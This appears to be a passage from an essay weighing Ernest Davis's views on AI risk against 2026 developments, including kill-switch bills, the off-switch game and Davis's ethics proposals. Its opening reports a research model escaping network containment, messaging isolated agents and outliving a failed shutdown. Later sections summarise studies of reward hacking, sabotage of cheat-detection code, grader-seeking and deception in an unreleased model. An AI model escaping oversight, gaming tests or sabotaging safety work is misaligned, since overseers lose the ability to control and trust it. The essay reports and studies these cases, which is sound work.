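In July 2026 an OpenAI research model got past the controls meant to keep it off the internet during a cybersecurity test. It broke into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, it used an internal service for distributing software both to reach the internet and to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. OpenAI had built the whole environment, but nobody had thought of that service as an exit. OpenAI's security response began on 5 July, the day after the service became unstable and went down.

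OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, the first time it had paused any part of AI development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays". The company estimated that monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much computing as the models being monitored.

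This wasn't enough. On 20 September, during a training task, another research model found a gap in the network filtering and sent a question to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run went on for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent layers of blocking.

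OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's revised safeguards. The company now trains its frontier models without internet access, and a central system can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The halt works through the shared machinery that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to put a stop function in a particular program. According to *Control Room*, OpenAI's description of the system, the models' output also stops if the system itself goes down.

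This is quite close to what Davis proposed in 2014. OpenAI has put the cut-off underneath the model, in a layer the model isn't supposed to reach, and has found a way to apply it to many jobs at once. The September run stopped when a person intervened, and the failed shutdown looks more like an engineering fault than a machine defending itself. Davis was right that people can build working switches for current systems, at least on their own computers, but wrong that it is very easy. OpenAI, one of the richest AI companies in the world, needed two pauses and a redesign of its research infrastructure, and its automatic shutdown failed a month after it had announced stronger safeguards.

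It is less clear how much this tells us about more capable machines. The 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to stop the job, and in September it took up to 18 minutes for a person to acknowledge the alert. Sending a question to a chatbot takes a moment, so even a perfect switch would have come too late to prevent it. At Bensinger's millionfold speed, a machine would do about 13 months of thinking in 35 seconds. No current model is known to think anywhere near that fast, but if one did, a delay that seems short to an engineer might be too long.

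Davis wanted to put his effort into law and regulation, and some lawmakers now want to require an off switch for AI. In July, Congressman Ted Lieu announced a bill that would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

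Frazier (2026) warned in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear who would use such a switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. Davis made an exception for systems that would be too disruptive to turn off, and these questions are hardest for those systems. A law might force operators to plan for that disruption, for example by keeping a conventional backup for the power grid. It would be much less effective against builders who don't want a switch, especially if they work abroad or run a stolen copy.

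## Whether the danger lies in AI's own aims or in misuse

Besides relying on off switches, Davis thought that a machine as intelligent as a person would have too much common sense to cause the catastrophes Bostrom described, and that its builders could give it adequate moral rules. If he was right, most of the remaining danger would come from people using AI badly.

### Paperclips and milk

In Bostrom's best-known example, somebody tells an AI to make paperclips and it turns the galaxy into them. Asking for exactly one million doesn't help, because the AI makes the million and then spends the universe's resources on checking its count. Davis told AI Impacts that a machine with common sense would see no point in this, or in committing mass murder to fetch the milk, an example he credited to Russell.

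Marcus and Davis (2019) made the same argument in *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust*, published in the *New York Times* four weeks after the interview. They thought the paperclip story extrapolated from the mindless AI of the day. A system that can only calculate correlations has no concept of harm, they wrote, but one that understood time, space and causality could follow a general instruction such as Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm.

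Asimov's own stories are largely about how such laws go wrong, but the bigger problem is the phrase "no point". Turning the world into paperclips is pointless by human standards, but a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would have a reason to do it, and common sense would help it do so efficiently. Davis's argument therefore works only if the machine shares human standards as well as knowing them.

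The essay is also less reassuring than it looks, because Marcus and Davis were describing machines that would grasp the basic concepts from the moment they were assembled. As long as the field stuck with deep learning, they wanted people to "greatly restrict" what the machines were allowed to do, because they considered anything else too risky. Companies have stuck with deep learning and let the resulting systems write software, browse the web and act as agents.

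### The admirable dead

In his 2014 review, Davis thought that understanding ethics as people now understand it was one of the easier problems in AI. Bostrom had written that a definition of moral terms must eventually come down to machine operations and the contents of memory registers, which makes the programmer's task look hopeless. Davis replied that people in the 1960s had used the same kind of argument against machine intelligence itself, which Bostrom assumed somebody would achieve. Davis also argued that a program would need to understand ethics to follow a story, or to manipulate people as Bostrom feared, since someone who seems completely amoral is bad at winning trust.

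Davis suggested choosing a set of admirable people, all dead, whose biographies the AI has read. Its builders would then tell it, "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." The people have to be dead because Bostrom would predict that the AI would manipulate the preferences of living ones. Davis meant the rule as a minimum standard to prevent extermination and enslavement, not as a guide to everyday decisions. He liked that it was easy to explain and resembled one of the ways people acquire a moral sense. He admitted that it was impossible until an AI had a very powerful understanding, but said the same was true of all Bostrom's solutions.

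The forum reply, *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, treated the idea as a serious candidate and looked for problems with it. The people need not be dead, since the rule could refer to what a living person would have disapproved of as of 2015. Future choices may also be too strange for the views of the dead to help much. For example, it is hard to know what they would have thought of tiny robots that give morphine to suffering wild animals. Somebody would also have to combine their conflicting opinions.

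These puzzles matter little for a rule that only has to forbid extermination, because almost any list of admirable people would object to that. A more serious objection in the reply is that an AI forbidden to do anything immoral might still build a second AI with slightly weaker safeguards. Many people would call that foolish but not immoral, so the rule might allow it, and a series of such steps could lead to an outcome the rule was meant to prevent. The reply also pointed out that predicting the opinions of the dead might be harder for an AI than taking over the economy, in which case AI would become dangerous before the safeguard could work.

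Davis defended the general idea to Long in 2019. A critic had objected that philosophers had failed to solve ethics in 2,000 years. Davis answered that machines only had to understand ethics well enough to avoid "spectacularly foolish and evil things", which didn't require the ultimate solution.

### Higher morality, and machines that are unsure

Bostrom worried that present-day morality might contain serious mistakes, and he considered designing a superintelligence that would work out a better one. Davis doubted that this could be done and thought it would be very bad if it could. He called the result "super ethics" and feared it might recommend exterminating humanity. In the review he recalled the King of Brobdingnag in *Gulliver's Travels*, who judges humans to be odious vermin. Davis thought people would be entitled to resist even if the king were right under the true theory of morality.

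He wrote that he would feel safer with a superintelligence guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that worked out morality for itself. The 1700 date is awkward for him because many admired people then accepted slavery, so a rule based on their opinions might not prevent the enslavement he wanted it to rule out. Bostrom does not want to freeze morality at any particular date for roughly this reason. Davis would freeze it because people can then at least predict roughly what they will get.

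Russell's proposal tries to avoid choosing a morality in advance by having the machine learn what people want while remaining unsure of it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell worked out the simplest case in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Let U be the value to a person of something the machine is considering, negative if it would do harm. The machine can act, switch itself off, or let the person decide. If the person knows U and stops only harmful actions, then

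E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the machine's expected value from letting the person decide, and the right side is the best expected value it can get by deciding alone. Suppose the machine assigns an 80% chance to the action being worth 10 and a 20% chance to it being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Letting the person decide has an expected value of 8, because the person would block the harmful case. A machine certain of U would gain nothing by letting the person decide, and the advantage shrinks if the person makes mistakes.

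Davis gave Long few details when he called Russell's approach "too clever by half". Its mathematics offers little protection from the incompetent design and bad people he worried about, since a badly designed machine may be wrongly certain of what people want, and one that defers to its owner may be deferring to a thief. If engineers can build a switch the machine can't block, the machine doesn't need a motive to leave it alone. But Russell's proposal does address why a machine that knows what people want would act on it, which Davis's common-sense argument leaves out.

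### Knowing what people value and acting on it

Davis wrote that if an AI can understand human morality, it is hard to see the technical difficulty in getting it to follow that morality. Bensinger, replying for MIRI, objected that a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them, and that an AI could likewise understand morality without adopting it. Bostrom's case rests on a similar premise, the orthogonality thesis. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of his argument, summarizes it as the view that a system's cognitive abilities are largely independent of its final goals.

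Bensinger also saw a problem of timing. If programmers define "Gandhi" and "preference" before the AI is intelligent, they have to rely on their own fallible definitions. If they wait and ask an intelligent AI for help, they need a way to know whether its answer is honest. He thought progress in ethics would also be harder to see than progress in computer vision, because people disagree about the right answers and a moral failure doesn't necessarily make the system less capable.

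Davis has turned out to be right about AI's understanding of ordinary morality. Dillion, Tandon, Gu and Gray, in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), compared GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 scenarios with people's average ratings and found a correlation of 0.95. The model learned moral terms from text, without anyone having to define them in terms of memory registers. This also eases Bensinger's timing problem, since models understood ordinary morality while they were still weak enough for people to check much of what they did.

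Whether models act on what they know is a separate question that needs to be answered by experiment. In The Economist's *Don’t trust AI until we build systems that earn trust*, Marcus said that a household robot would need to recognize the value of human life before it left the factory, and that its makers couldn't leave its values to whatever its training data happened to contain. Developers try to train language models to behave well, but they can't write a rule into a neural network and be sure that the model will follow it, and other training can weaken that behavior.

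### What training does to a model's aims

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. When they then asked it selected questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. When the researchers changed the training requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a security class, the same code no longer had this effect. The model had apparently learned something broader than a bad coding habit, and what it learned depended on whether the assistant in the examples seemed to be betraying the user.

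Few developers would train a model on thousands of hidden security flaws. MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues tested a more realistic kind of training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, on real coding tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other settings. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on those tasks reduced the wider misconduct by 75–90%, though it still cheated.

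In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI asked what a model is trying to do when it scores well. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that had no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. A model that wanted to help its users should have ignored the grader's wishes, so longer training seems to have changed the model's aims.

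Similar problems have since led OpenAI to drop the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported more deception and difficulty staying within authorized tasks. These problems are harder to dismiss as products of an artificial experiment because OpenAI found them in a model it wanted to sell. But the tests also caught them before the model was released.

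*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) is better news for Davis. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic, and the agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is close to the ordinary engineering Davis recommended, in which people find a fault and fix it. But the agents worked only on failures that could be measured. In the excerpt from *Rebooting AI* published by The Economist, Davis and Marcus praised engineers who build an elevator to hold five tons when they expect a load of half a ton. Nobody yet knows how to build a similar safety margin into a model's honesty, and a method that relies on tests would miss a model that behaved well only while being tested.

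Davis had told Long that he would reconsider if some AI systems "inherently" turned to malevolence or to purposes of their own. Betley's result doesn't meet that condition, because the researchers chose the bad examples. MacDiarmid's comes closer, but the model had been given information about the cheats beforehand. The o3 experiment is the best candidate, since the tendency grew during a standard kind of training and nobody set out to produce it. But the run omitted the safety training that a released model would get, and pleasing a grader is very different from seeking power. The condition isn't clearly met, though Davis's description of such a turn as "wildly unlikely" now looks much too strong.

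### The Riemann hypothesis

In his review, Davis mentions another of Bostrom's examples, in which an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis takes over the earth's resources, then the galaxy's, to get more computing power. The hypothesis is an 1859 mathematical conjecture related to how often prime numbers occur. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* suggests that the scenario may go back to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI.

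On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had discovered with the company's Claude model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement and several separate programs had checked the reasoning. Alpöge says he guided the work toward a promising combination of ideas before Claude "far outpaced" him near the end (announcement quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Claude did not destroy the solar system to find the proof.

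This doesn't refute Bostrom, whose example assumed a superintelligence that could bring any resource on earth under its control and pursued the proof as an overriding goal. Claude had no such power, and a mathematician was guiding its work. Bostrom and Davis would both have predicted an uneventful proof under those conditions, so the lack of a catastrophe is almost no evidence for either of them. The proof does show that the theorem was within reach of a much weaker machine than the example suggests. It also fits Davis's advice in the review that nobody should write a program that thinks it has a blank check to spend the world's resources.

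Yudkowsky took the proof as a warning. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes him comparing it to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is well short of weapons grade. He was concerned that the methods should work for anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. Williams also considers that the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. Either way, the proof is better evidence of how soon very capable machines might arrive than of what their aims would be.

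### Misuse so far

Davis's ranking looks strong judged by damage already done. The Record reported in October 2026 that hackers had stolen about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance late that month, and that the FBI blamed North Korea. Futurism's account of Binance's investigation describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. No AI acting on its own aims is known to have caused a loss of that size.

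How much AI mattered in the theft is in dispute. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the only new element was the AI tool, which belonged to Binance, and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, the theft is weak evidence that AI makes criminals more capable and better evidence for Davis's older worry about insecure connected technology.

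Fake news was his most urgent example, and AI's contribution to it is easier to isolate. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao, Grossman and colleagues showed 8,221 Americans either real propaganda articles, mostly from Russian or Iranian campaigns, or articles that GPT-3 had written to make the same points. About 24% of people who read no article agreed with the claims, compared with 47% of those who read the real propaganda and 44% of those who read GPT-3's version. The study measured agreement immediately after reading, so it doesn't show how much such articles change minds in ordinary life. But GPT-3 was nearly as persuasive as the real propaganda despite its ludicrous mistakes, so AI can evidently be misused before it has common sense.

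It is still unclear which danger will be larger over Davis's 200 years. Misuse should come first even if Bostrom is right, because people can misuse a weak system, but an AI needs considerable ability before it can do much damage in pursuing its own aims. The two dangers also overlap, since the skills that would make an agent dangerous by itself also help a criminal who hijacks it.

### Where others stand now

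Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, hold a position that resembles Davis's in several ways. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that how fast people and organizations change will determine how soon AI has its effects. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this ends in superintelligence. Like Davis, they focus much of their effort on institutions, and they call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. Resilience helps whether an attack on a bank comes from a thief or from a machine, so people can work on it without first deciding which danger is greater.

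Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is far more worried than Davis. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports his personal estimate that the risk of extinction within a decade is above 10%. That is at least ten times Davis's 1% ceiling, for a much worse outcome in a twentieth of the time, although his estimate may include some extinction through misuse. Hubinger judged current models to be low-risk, so most of his disagreement with Davis is about future systems.
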